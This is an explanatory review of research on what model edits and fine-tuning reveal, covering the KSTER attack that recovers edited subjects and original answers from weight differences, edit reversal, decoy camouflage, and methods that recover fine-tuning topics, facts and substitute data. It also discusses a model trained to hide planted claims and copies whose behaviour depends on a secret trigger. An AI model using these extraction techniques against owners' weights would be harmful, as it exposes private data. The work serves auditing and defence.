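The popular editing methods, called locate-then-edit, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer. Suppose Lind has replaced Holt as the trade ministry's chief negotiator. The subject is "the chief negotiator", the relation is the name of the person in the post, and the ministry wants to change the answer from Holt to Lind.

Each layer of a language model contains a weight matrix, W, that works somewhat like a lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies editing to an alternative to the transformer, describes W as turning one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value. The important key for editing is the signal at the last token of the fact's subject, and its value affects what the model goes on to say about that subject. An edit changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

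The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It works in three steps:

1. Run a sentence about the subject through the model and record the key, k.
2. Search for a new value that makes the model give the new answer.
3. Calculate the weight change, ΔW, that makes k produce the new value.

The formula for the third step is

ΔW = r kᵀ C⁻¹ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k).

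Here k is the key written as a column of numbers, and kᵀ is the same key as a row. The residual, r, is the new value minus the old one. C, the covariance matrix, summarises the keys of ordinary text, usually from Wikipedia, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that ΔW times k equals r.

C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so the edit disturbs other facts less. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such safeguard. In the ROME paper's experiments, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, always learned the new answer when fine-tuned on a single fact, but then failed nearly 90% of the test questions about neighbouring subjects.

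*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods. It puts the keys of all the edited subjects side by side in a matrix K and their residuals in a matrix R, and calculates

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME inserts the new value exactly, while MEMIT uses a close approximation so that it can solve for many facts together. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, each with its own weight change ΔW, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024).

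The third method, from *AlphaEdit* (2024), aims to protect existing knowledge more strictly. It adds a matrix P that removes every direction used by the keys the owner wants to preserve. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, the formula is

ΔW = R Kᵀ P (K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹.

### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the leak. Suppose the chief negotiator's key is (0.6, 0.8), the residual is (2, 0), and C is the identity matrix. The bottom of the ROME fraction is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the change is simply r times kᵀ:

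ΔW = [[1.2, 1.6], [0, 0]].

When the key comes in, the top row adds 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2 to the value and the bottom row adds 0, as the ministry intended. But the top row, (1.2, 1.6), is twice the key, so anyone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones can find the direction of the subject's key without knowing the subject.

The attacker now needs to find which subject this direction corresponds to. They run candidate subjects through the old model, record each one's key, and score it by the cosine of the angle between the key and the row, ignoring the sign. Dividing the row by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and the candidates' keys already have length 1.

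| Candidate | Key | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief negotiator | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 | 1 |
| The trade minister | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| The press officer | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 | 0 |

In a real model, C is not the identity matrix and it bends the row away from the key. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because ordinary text uses the first direction more. The row then points along (0.15, 0.8). The true subject scores 0.90, and an innocent candidate with the key (0, 1) scores 0.98 and wins. Multiplying the change by C fixes this, because C cancels C⁻¹ in the formula:

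ΔW C = r kᵀ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k).

Every row is again a multiple of the key. The attacker can estimate C from public text.

MEMIT mixes many keys together, but the same approach works. Multiplying both sides of its formula by (C + K Kᵀ) and rearranging gives

ΔW C = (R − ΔW K) Kᵀ.

The part in brackets is a grid of coefficients, so each row of ΔW C is a weighted mixture of the edited subjects' keys. The attacker can see the space these keys span, but not the individual keys. The score is now the share of a candidate key's length that lies inside this space, rather than an angle to one key. The score is 1 for a key entirely inside the space and 0 for a key at right angles to it. The keys from a hundred edits span at most 100 directions out of thousands, so an unrelated subject's key is unlikely to fit well by accident.

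The attacker can also tell how many facts the owner edited from the rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions in it. For AlphaEdit, the same rearrangement gives ΔW = (R − ΔW K) Kᵀ P. The attacker therefore doesn't need C, but has to apply P to each candidate key before scoring it.

### Finding the subject

Sun and colleagues turned this algebra into a two-stage attack called KSTER, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The first stage finds the subjects. The owner's key came from a particular sentence about the subject. It matters little that the attacker doesn't know this sentence, because in the layer that the attack uses, the model attends mostly to the subject's own tokens, so the key is nearly the same in any sentence. The researchers put every candidate into the same sentence, "The mother tongue of … is …", even when it made no sense.

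The researchers tested the attack on GPT-J, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The edits came from two standard collections. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones in sentences for the model to complete, and zsRE consists of questions and answers. The researchers made 10, 50 or 100 edits at once with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and gave the attacker a list of candidate subjects taken from 2,000 entries.

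On average, the attack found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects. It returns only as many names as there are edits, so a success rate of 95% on 100 edits means five wrong names. It also found the subject of every ROME edit, but it was tested on only five single edits for each model and collection.

The attack worked almost as well with far more candidates. When the researchers enlarged the list to 10 million names of people from the film database IMDb, the attack found 93% to 97% of the subjects of 100 MEMIT edits. It also worked when the owner made as many as ten batches of 100 edits before the attacker saw the new version. The attack needed only a rough estimate of C. Its results for MEMIT levelled off at 100 text samples, although the researchers normally used 100,000.

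Access to the weights made a large difference. Sun and colleagues also tried a gray-box attack, which picks the subjects for which the model's output probabilities changed most after editing. It nearly matched the main attack on some batches of 10 edits, but with 100 edits it found between 43% and 96% of the subjects, depending on the model and method. Making many edits at once also shifts the model's answers about other subjects, so the edited ones are harder to identify.

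### Finding the question

The attacker now knows that the ministry changed something about its chief negotiator, but not whether it was the person's name, salary or phone number. The second stage of KSTER tries a list of question templates on both versions and looks for a sudden rise in confidence. It measures this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one. The score is

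(entropy before − entropy after) / entropy after.

Suppose the entropy for "The chief negotiator's name is" drops from 3 to 0.1, while the entropy for "The chief negotiator's salary is" drops from 3 to 2.5. The first template scores 29 and the second 0.2, so the attacker concludes that the ministry changed the name.

The attacker can then ask the new version this question to learn the new answer, and ask the old version to learn the original one. The table gives the results for 100 MEMIT edits, with ranges across the three models. The attacker had 1,000 templates to choose from.

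| What the attacker recovers | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94–99% | 98–99% |
| Template, first guess | 47–51% | 8–33% |
| Template, within 20 guesses | 94–99% | 55–83% |
| Original answer, first guess | 32–35% | 7–28% |
| Original answer, within 20 guesses | 74–81% | 42–65% |

The attack identifies subjects very reliably but often gets the original answer wrong on the first try. The lowest results for original answers, 7% and 42%, may be a copying error, because the same figures appear elsewhere in the paper for a different model, editing method and measure. Without them, the lowest results are 25% and 62%.

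Many of the wrong templates are close to the correct one. One edit was about where the British metal band Anaal Nathrakh was created. The correct template ranked 17th, behind others such as "The headquarters of … is in", apparently because the model represented the band as something with a location rather than as a musical group. An attacker would still learn that the edit was about a place. In a smaller group of failures, the correct template ranked near the bottom because the edit made the model's predictions less certain while raising the probability of the new answer.

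Once the attacker knows the subject, the edited model's unusual confidence reveals most of the rest of the edit, so the old version helps less at this stage than might be expected. A simpler method uses only the new version and picks the template with the lowest entropy. Its first guess was right for 31% to 37% of the CounterFact edits, and within 20 guesses it found 92% to 99% of the templates, almost as many as the full method.

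### What the attacker needs

An attacker using KSTER works out from the weight change which question to ask, then gets the original answer by asking the old version. Sun and colleagues are especially concerned about owners who use editing to remove private facts. If the ministry edits out an official's phone number after publishing the earlier version, anyone who thought to ask that version for the number could already get it, but now an attacker can use the edit to work out whose number to ask for.

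The attacker needs the weights from before and after the edit, and must also know the editing method. The method may not be hard to work out, since only a few are popular and the positions of the changed matrices show which layers the owner edited. An attacker could try each method's formula in turn.

A bigger limitation is that the candidate lists must contain the correct answer. A list of 10 million names covers most people an attacker might care about, but it wouldn't include a code-named project. When the true subject is missing, the attack still returns the wrong candidates that score best, though their low scores might warn the attacker. Sun and colleagues suggest that future attacks could search for the subject without a list.

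The correct template can be harder to find in a longer list. When the list grew from 1,000 to 10,000 templates, the share of correct templates found within 20 guesses fell by 4 percentage points or less in five of six tests, but by 11 points for Qwen2.5 on zsRE. The paper gives the largest drop as 2 points, which doesn't match its own figures.

In the experiments, editing was also the only change between the two versions. If the ministry fine-tuned and edited its model before the same release, the weight difference would contain both changes. Fine-tuning all the weights would probably hide the low-rank pattern, at least in part.

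### When only the edited model is available

Someone who downloads the model after the edit has no original weights to subtract from the edited ones. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* shows that the edited weights alone can reveal the new answer. The method, EditScope, trains one layer of the model on 600 example edits. For each example, the researchers insert the edited matrix, feed in the same five meaningless tokens, and train the layer to output the answer that the edit installed. Because the input never changes, the layer has to get the answer from the matrix.

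EditScope gave the right answer for 91% to 99% of ROME edits outside its training set, depending on the model. Its accuracy was still at least 85% when the training set had no examples of the relation. Results were less consistent on MEMIT edits, with 91% accuracy on Qwen2.5 and 66% on Mistral, and accuracy was below 3% on AlphaEdit edits. This is probably because ROME makes the model far too confident in the new answer, which leaves a strong mark on the matrix, while AlphaEdit avoids this overconfidence.

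The example edits seem to start from the original weights, which someone in this position is assumed not to have. They would have to make examples by editing the already edited model, which might work less well. EditScope also doesn't identify the subject. It could show that the ministry had installed the answer "Lind" somewhere, and a separate classifier could help guess the relation. That classifier's accuracy was 92% to 99% with two possible relations, but only 27% to 65% with 30.

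#### Bringing back the old answer

The old answer often remains in the weights too. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. A ROME edit adds a rank-one piece, often a large one compared with what was there before. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* therefore removes the largest pieces of the edited matrix to recover the old answer. This needs no training and no information about the edit.

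For ROME, this restored the original model's next token in 94% of cases on GPT2-XL (an older model with 1.5 billion parameters), about 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5. It required removing at most 15 pieces. For MEMIT, the best results were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit's changes are much less concentrated, and the best result on Llama 3 was 64%, after removing 2,162 pieces.

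These figures overstate how many facts the reversal recovers. One edit changed the headquarters of the Greek army to Glasgow, and the reversal restored "Athens, Greece". Another edit made the model complete "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "London", and the reversal restored "the age of 8". That counts as a success because it matches the original model's output, even though it doesn't reveal where he died.

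Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask on thousands of edits. The mask sets between 4.5% and 15% of the edited matrix to zero. On edits it had not been trained on, it made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases, so different edits rely on many of the same weights. The researchers argue that ROME and MEMIT leave the original fact in the model and write an exaggerated signal that captures the attention of later layers.

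This would explain why an edit often leaves related facts unchanged. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. If the ministry edits only the name the model gives for its chief negotiator, someone may still learn, without any attack, that Holt has the job by asking the model what she does.

Changing the input can also bring back old answers. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short prefix to put before a question. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of facts outside the training set. A user can't type that prefix, because it is a set of internal signals, but a version made of ordinary text restored 49%, and anyone with a chat window could use it once someone had found it.

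To train the main prefix, however, the researchers used the original model's outputs and 1,000 facts whose old and new answers they knew. The prefix also raised the share of facts that unedited models recalled correctly, from 36% to 55% on average, so part of its success may come from making models better at recalling facts in general. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes another attack, which recovers edited facts without the original model by splitting the words of a question into unusual tokens.

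#### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing the largest pieces of a matrix undoes every edit at once. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo only chosen edits. They assume that each edit occupies a few entries within the large pieces, and they train the method to learn how far to shrink each entry towards zero. The method needs the subject and relation of each fact to reverse, but not the original weights, because its training target is the model with its large pieces removed.

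The researchers made 100 edits to a model and reversed 50 of them. With ROME on GPT2-XL and CounterFact facts, the model then gave the original model's next token for 96% of the reversed facts and still gave the edited model's next token for 74% of the remaining edits. With MEMIT on Llama 3, the figures fell to 59% and 55%. A simpler approach, editing the chosen facts back with AlphaEdit, also reversed 59% in that test and kept 77% of the other edits. With ROME on GPT2-XL and zsRE facts, however, the new method kept 77% of the other edits, compared with 47% for the simpler approach.

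Reversing an edit is of little use to a thief who has both versions, since the old one still gives the old answers. It is more useful to someone who has only the edited version and has a particular fact in mind. If they suspect that the ministry edited Holt's phone number, they could try to recover the old number, though they would have no original model to check it against.

### Hiding the subject among decoys

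Sun and colleagues also propose a defence against KSTER, called subspace camouflage. The owner mixes decoys, which are the keys of unrelated subjects, into the weight change, and adjusts the change so that it still has the intended effect on the true subjects. A setting, α, controls how strongly the decoys count.

In the two-number example, suppose the trade minister, with key (1, 0), is the decoy and α is 3. The mixed key is (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (1, 0) = (3.6, 0.8). The owner builds the change from this key and rescales it so that the chief negotiator's key still produces the residual (2, 0):

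ΔW = [[2.57, 0.57], [0, 0]].

The edit still works, because 2.57 × 0.6 + 0.57 × 0.8 is 2, allowing for rounding. But the trade minister now scores 0.98 and the chief negotiator 0.76, so the attacker picks the wrong person. The defence also has a drawback, because hiding one subject does more damage to the model's knowledge of another. The original edit shifted the first number of the trade minister's value by 1.2, while the camouflaged one shifts it by 2.57.

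The researchers tested the defence with 100 edits to Llama 3. The table shows their CounterFact results, with MEMIT first and AlphaEdit second in each cell. A higher average rank means the true subjects were further down the attacker's list of 2,000 candidates. The last column shows how often the model still gave the true answer about a decoy.

| α | Average rank of true subjects | Edits that worked | Correct facts about decoys |
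|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 51 / 51 | 95% / 94% | 51% / 52% |
| 1 | 149 / 150 | 98% / 99% | 51% / 51% |
| 3 | 206 / 235 | 96% / 100% | 43% / 42% |
| 5 | 394 / 399 | 96% / 100% | 36% / 22% |
| 7 | 634 / 614 | 91% / 46% | 23% / 13% |

Sun and colleagues recommend a strength α of about 5, where the edits still work and the model keeps most of its general ability. But at that strength, the model loses about a third of its correct answers about decoys with MEMIT and more than half with AlphaEdit. The safe range is narrower on zsRE, where only 59% of MEMIT edits worked at α = 4.

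Weak camouflage may protect very little. At α = 1, the true subjects' average rank is almost exactly what it would be if the 100 decoys took the first 100 places and the 100 true subjects took the next 100. An attacker who doubled the length of their list might then find nearly all the true subjects. Even at α = 5, the true subjects' average rank is in the top fifth of the list. For single ROME edits, the true subject's average rank is only 17 at the strongest setting tested, so a patient attacker could check every name above it.

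### Checking what an update changed

Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators and independent auditors also use KSTER, to check whether an owner made only the corrections it announced. They want "edit auditability" to become a standard requirement. An auditor could compare a news-summarising model with its previous version, using a list of politicians, parties and companies. If the publisher had announced only corrections to sports results but a party leader's name ranked first, the auditor would know to check what the model says about that leader.

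Auditors who have only the new version could use the methods in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, one of which can flag an edited matrix without any candidate facts. This test removes the largest pieces of the matrix one after another and counts how many different continuations the model gives to the same ordinary text. For GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36, so the test may miss some edits in newer models.

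Camouflage makes both stealing and auditing harder. Sun and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the structure of the weight change alone whether the owner used decoys. A publisher could therefore use the defence to hide a political edit from an auditor, who might end up questioning decoys that the publisher never meant to change. An honest owner could avoid this problem by giving the auditor a confidential list of its edits and decoys. The auditor could then repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published weights.

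## What private knowledge can be recovered from a fine-tuned model?

An edit changes a handful of facts, but fine-tuning can put thousands of documents into a model, and no formula links the weight change to any one of them. Researchers have still recovered a lot about the training data by comparing fine-tuned models with their base models, from its general subject to its exact wording. There is less evidence for the more exact recoveries.

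| What the attacker recovers | Example from the trade ministry's model |
|---|---|
| Topic | The training papers were about trade, mostly steel |
| Purpose | The model drafts replies to journalists in the house style |
| Substitute data | A set of public articles that trains a similar model |
| Particular facts | The quota figure in the ministry's opening offer |
| Verbatim text | A paragraph of the negotiating memo |

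An attacker doesn't have to work through these in order. For example, they could find good substitute data without learning a single private fact.

### The subject of the training data

Fine-tuning on one subject shifts a model towards that subject even when the input has nothing to do with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measures this shift in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The method is called the Activation Difference Lens:

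1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and record the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Insert the average difference into the model and record which tokens it then predicts.
4. Add a scaled-up copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, which pushes its answers towards the training data.

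Averaging over many web texts cancels what is specific to each text and leaves what the fine-tuning added across all of them. When the researchers applied this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

An AI agent received these outputs and could also ask both models five questions. A second AI model then graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent identified the broad subject or aim of the training in 91% of cases and earned a grade of at least 4, which usually requires specific details, in 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the broad subject or aim in 39% of cases and earned at least a 4 in 1%, even with 50 questions.

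The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. All the documents in each training set shared a subject, so a constant shift towards that subject improved the model's predictions. Removing the shift made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

Diff Mining, the method from Kocher and colleagues, needs only the models' output scores. By default, it takes 1,000 web texts and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each of the first 30 positions. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on. A token can top the ranking even if its probability is still too low for the model ever to write it, so the method can detect changes that a user would never see.

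The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. In any one context, every token's logit differs from the logarithm of its probability by the same constant, so an attacker who has the probabilities gets the same lists. But the attacker needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so a service that returns only the few most likely tokens would not provide enough.

Both methods also detected a preference for cats in a model trained only on number sequences. Another model with that preference had generated the sequences, and training on them transferred the preference. An attacker who uses these methods therefore learns how training changed the model, which does not always match the subject of the training data.

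It may eventually be possible to identify training data from one set of weights, without a base model for comparison. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) turn a model's weights into a graph and train a second network to predict facts about the model from that graph. They trained small models on different mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, and the second network estimated each source's share of the mixture with an average error of 12 percentage points. On another set of models, it detected whether a model had been fine-tuned with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It also identified which weights had changed with 95% accuracy, compared with about 76% for always answering "unchanged".

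These models had between 90,000 and 5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models that organisations fine-tune. The attacker would also need many similar models with known training data, and could measure only the shares of sources they had thought to include.

### What the training was for

It is more useful to know what a model learned to do than to know that it learned about steel. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Other researchers had trained this version on 52 invented claims about reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training), then trained it to hide those claims. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. In a single pass, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a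 programming language).

This result is impressive for a model trained against disclosure, but an attacker would learn less than it suggests. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. They counted "math" as a match for the claim that reward models prefer answers which reassure users that maths can be difficult, which an outsider could hardly work out from that one word. The ranking also included tokens such as "for", "in" and "XYZ".

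The choice of web text affects which words the comparison brings up. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a claim about Spanish answers, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities. An attacker who suspected that the ministry's model dealt with steel could therefore run the comparison on articles about steel.

Sometimes a few tokens are enough to show what a model was fine-tuned for. For a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems before answering, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These suggest training in step-by-step reasoning, whatever the subject.

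#### Training a model to describe its own changes

It would be more convenient to ask the model directly. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a LoRA adapter for this purpose, using a method called diff interpretation tuning:

1. Choose thousands of topics, and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each.
2. Train one adapter so that any of these copies, with the adapter loaded on top, names its topic when asked.
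3. Load the adapter onto a fine-tuned model that was not among the copies, and ask the same question.

In the first test, each copy brought up its topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers used 4,660 copies for training and kept 100 for the test. An AI grader scored the answers from 1 to 5 by how closely they matched the true topic. With the adapter, Qwen3 averaged 4.76 and Gemma 3 averaged 4.82, both with 4 billion parameters. When asked without the adapter, the same models scored 1.21 and 1.12. The adapter worked without the secret code, and it still worked when an invisible character replaced the code.

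In the second test, each copy was trained on 100 invented news stories that elaborated on one headline, such as a dragon boat race at a festival in Vancouver. The training data did not include the headline, but with an adapter the copies could produce a good version of it. These versions scored 4.22 for Qwen3 and 4.56 for Gemma 3.

The adapters failed on any task they had not trained for. The topic adapter scored at most 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter at most 1.22 on topics, about the same as with no adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to reveal the secret codes. It got none of 100 right on any of five models, no better than guessing a three-digit number. They suggest that a model can easily produce a version of a hidden behaviour, but finding its trigger requires running a learned detector backwards.

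The adapters were trained on very small LoRA changes. They also worked well on larger LoRA changes, but for Qwen3 they performed noticeably worse when fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

An attacker could try this on the ministry's model, since its base is public. They would invent several thousand negotiating positions, fine-tune a copy of the base on each, and train an adapter to state the position. But they would first need to know roughly what kind of secret they wanted. Each copy in the experiments also held only one topic or headline, while the ministry's model would hold hundreds of positions.

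### Public texts that train a similar model

An attacker may not need the ministry's papers if other texts would have the same effect in training. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that searches public text for such substitutes. To use it, the attacker needs the weights of both the base and the fine-tuned model.

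It relies on gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make the model predict the text worse as quickly as possible. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so a text's training effect is its gradient with the sign reversed. SELECT looks for texts whose combined training effect points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one:

1. If the private task is classification, have the fine-tuned model label every public text.
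2. Compute each text's gradient at the base model and at several points on the straight line from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights. These points stand in for the intermediate versions that the attacker never saw.
3. Reverse the signs to get the training effects.
4. Choose the text that brings the sum of the chosen texts' effects closest to the direction of the weight difference.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are enough texts, usually 1,000.

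To save time and memory, the researchers compute gradients only for the last layer and compress each one to 4,096 numbers.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the ministry's fine-tuning raised both by 2, so the weight difference is (2, 2). The attacker has three public articles. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between each article's training effect and the weight difference. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way.

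| Article | Gradient | Training effect | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.89 |
| Steel tariffs, from another newspaper | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.89 |
| Fishing quotas | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | 0.71 |

SELECT picks one steel article and then the fishing article, because their effects add up to (3, 1) + (0, 2) = (3, 3), a perfect match. An attacker who took the two best individual matches would pick both steel articles. Their effects add up to (6, 2), which still matches at only 0.89.

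The printed formula omits the minus sign, so taken literally it would favour texts that push the model away from the fine-tuned version. It also adds up the individual scores, so the highest total would always come from the texts with the highest individual scores. In the experiments, choosing texts that way is a separate method with much worse results, so SELECT presumably works as described here.

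#### How good are the substitutes?

Morris and colleagues trained new models on the chosen texts and compared them with models trained on random public texts and models trained on the real data. The classification tests used GPT-2, and the web text tests used two sizes of Llama 3.2. The web text rows give perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

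| Test | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries by type (DBpedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews by sentiment (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, 3 billion parameters | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, 1 billion parameters | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT closed almost two thirds of the gap between random texts and the real data on AG News, and one third on film reviews. The fine-tuned model labelled the random texts too, so the improvement came from the choice of texts, not the labels. Choosing the texts that individually matched best gave only 48% on AG News, because they were too similar to each other.

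The results for web text are harder to interpret. For the smaller Llama model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, nearly the same as SELECT's 2.61, with far less work. The paper also contradicts itself about which of two collections was private and which public. In all the tests, the researchers trained for 100 passes over the chosen texts and kept the version that did best on a validation set, which an attacker without the real data wouldn't have.

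The chosen texts are substitutes for the private documents, none of which were in the public pool in the main experiments. They were barely more similar to the private documents than random texts were. On one measure of difference in meaning, the distance from the private AG News articles was 1.07 for SELECT and 1.11 for random texts, while a sample of the private articles scored about 0.69. For the web text, the distances were almost identical, at 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random texts for the larger model.

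Morris and colleagues also mixed real training documents into the public pool, and SELECT's results improved as the share of those documents rose. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate private data that has leaked into a public collection. This is possible, but random selection would also pick up more real training documents as their share grew, so the improvement alone doesn't show that SELECT can distinguish them from the rest of the pool.

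How well the substitutes work also depends on the pool they are chosen from. For AG News, a pool of Wikipedia passages gave 79% accuracy and a pool of film reviews gave 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing between four topics. An attacker interested in the ministry would use trade journalism, speeches and published reports. A model trained on a selection of these might write competently about tariffs, but it could not learn the ministry's unpublished quota offer from them, because no public document contains it.

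An attacker who already has the fine-tuned model would use substitute data mainly to give the same skill to a different model, such as a newer and stronger one.

### Names, numbers and other facts

The most direct evidence on private facts comes from Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, makes the fine-tuned model write freely while exaggerating whatever distinguishes it from the base. It uses only output probabilities:

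1. Leave out the markers that normally open a conversation, so that the model simply continues text and doesn't try to answer a question.
2. Start from nothing, or from a single word such as "The" or "In", so that the attacker doesn't have to guess the subject.
3. At each step, score every possible next token by the square of its fine-tuned probability divided by its base probability, and pick the next token according to these scores.

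The score uses the formula that Wu and colleagues used to recover deleted text, with the base model in place of the version after deletion. Suppose that after "The", the ministry's model gives "company" a probability of 0.02 and "tariff" 0.01, while the base model gives them 0.02 and 0.0005. "Company" scores 0.02² / 0.02 = 0.02, and "tariff" scores 0.01² / 0.0005 = 0.2, so "tariff" is now ten times as likely to be chosen as "company". A cut-off again excludes very unlikely tokens, here those with less than a tenth of the probability of the fine-tuned model's top choice.

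The researchers tested this on models trained on invented facts about five subjects, including cake baking, a drug's approval and Roman concrete. They generated 50 texts from each model and had an AI model summarise what the training seemed to contain. Another AI model graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required two to four exact names, numbers or procedures, and a 5 required at least five. A summary that only identified the subject could get at most 2.

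The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same scale, even though it needs access to the model's internals. When a different AI model wrote the summaries, the grade reached 4 in all 20 cases under the same grading rules, so the attacker's results depend partly on which model summarises the 50 texts.

A high grade means that the summary contained correct details, but an attacker may not be able to tell them from the wrong ones. Details that recur across the 50 texts are presumably more reliable, but repeated details can also be wrong.

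For example, a fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the output for all five subjects, although she was not one of the planted facts. The AI model that wrote the training documents tended to reuse her name, and for four subjects she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. For cake baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the recovered texts. Brzozowski and colleagues see this as a way to trace which AI model generated a training set. For the ministry, it suggests that names that recur in the background, like that of the official who signs every letter, could leak as easily as the facts it was trying to teach the model.

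### Whole passages

The same researchers also tried the method on models fine-tuned on four public datasets of cause-and-effect questions. It identified almost every dataset when a model had trained on only one and the answers did not include written-out reasoning. It identified all four when one model had trained on them together. The output included word-for-word copies of the datasets' question templates.

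Templates are the easiest text to recover because they appear in many training examples. The ministry's templates are its standard openings, disclaimers and sign-offs. They contain no secrets, but recovering them would help someone imitate the ministry's letters.

Evidence that attackers can recover a passage that occurs only once in the training data is much weaker. When attackers compared the answers of two model versions, they usually needed text that was repeated in the data or a substantial opening part of the passage, such as its first half.

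### From planted facts to a ministry's papers

Most of these experiments used artificial models that make recovery easier than it would be in practice, mainly because their training data repeats the facts far more often. The models with planted facts usually trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total), all written to reinforce between 5 and 15 key facts. A ministry might mention its opening offer in only two memos. Banaei and colleagues found that a document seen once leaves only a faint trace in a model, so recovery rates for planted facts are a poor guide to the chance of recovering that offer. They are a much better guide for the ministry's long-standing position on steel, which might appear in hundreds of briefings.

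Real fine-tuning also covers more subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests three more realistic models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to interpret biomedical images, pictures of food and satellite images. The documents in each training set resembled each other less, and the trace almost disappeared. An AI agent given the trace could still sometimes describe the purpose of the training, and did so better than an agent that could only chat with the models. But when the agent with the trace could also question the models, it mostly concluded that they had learned to follow instructions about images. It couldn't send them images, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

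The method also found little or no trace of the general training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. This training changes almost every block of weights a little. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that only 2 of the 339 blocks in Qwen2.5-7B stayed exactly the same between the base and chat versions, and none of the 291 in Llama 3.1 8B did. An attacker therefore can't narrow the search by looking for the part of the file that changed, as they can with an edit.

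However, general training doesn't hide narrow training that comes after it. The agent identified planted facts about as well when researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the original base model as when they compared them with the chat model that had been fine-tuned. If the ministry started from a chat model, an attacker who had only the original base would be at little disadvantage.

#### Does it work on large models?

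Private knowledge may be harder to recover from large models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found that the relative change was three to four times as large in Qwen models with under 1 billion parameters as in those with 3 billion or more, although the models also differed in other ways. In Brzozowski and colleagues' experiments, three of the four combinations graded below 4 involved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the largest model tested.

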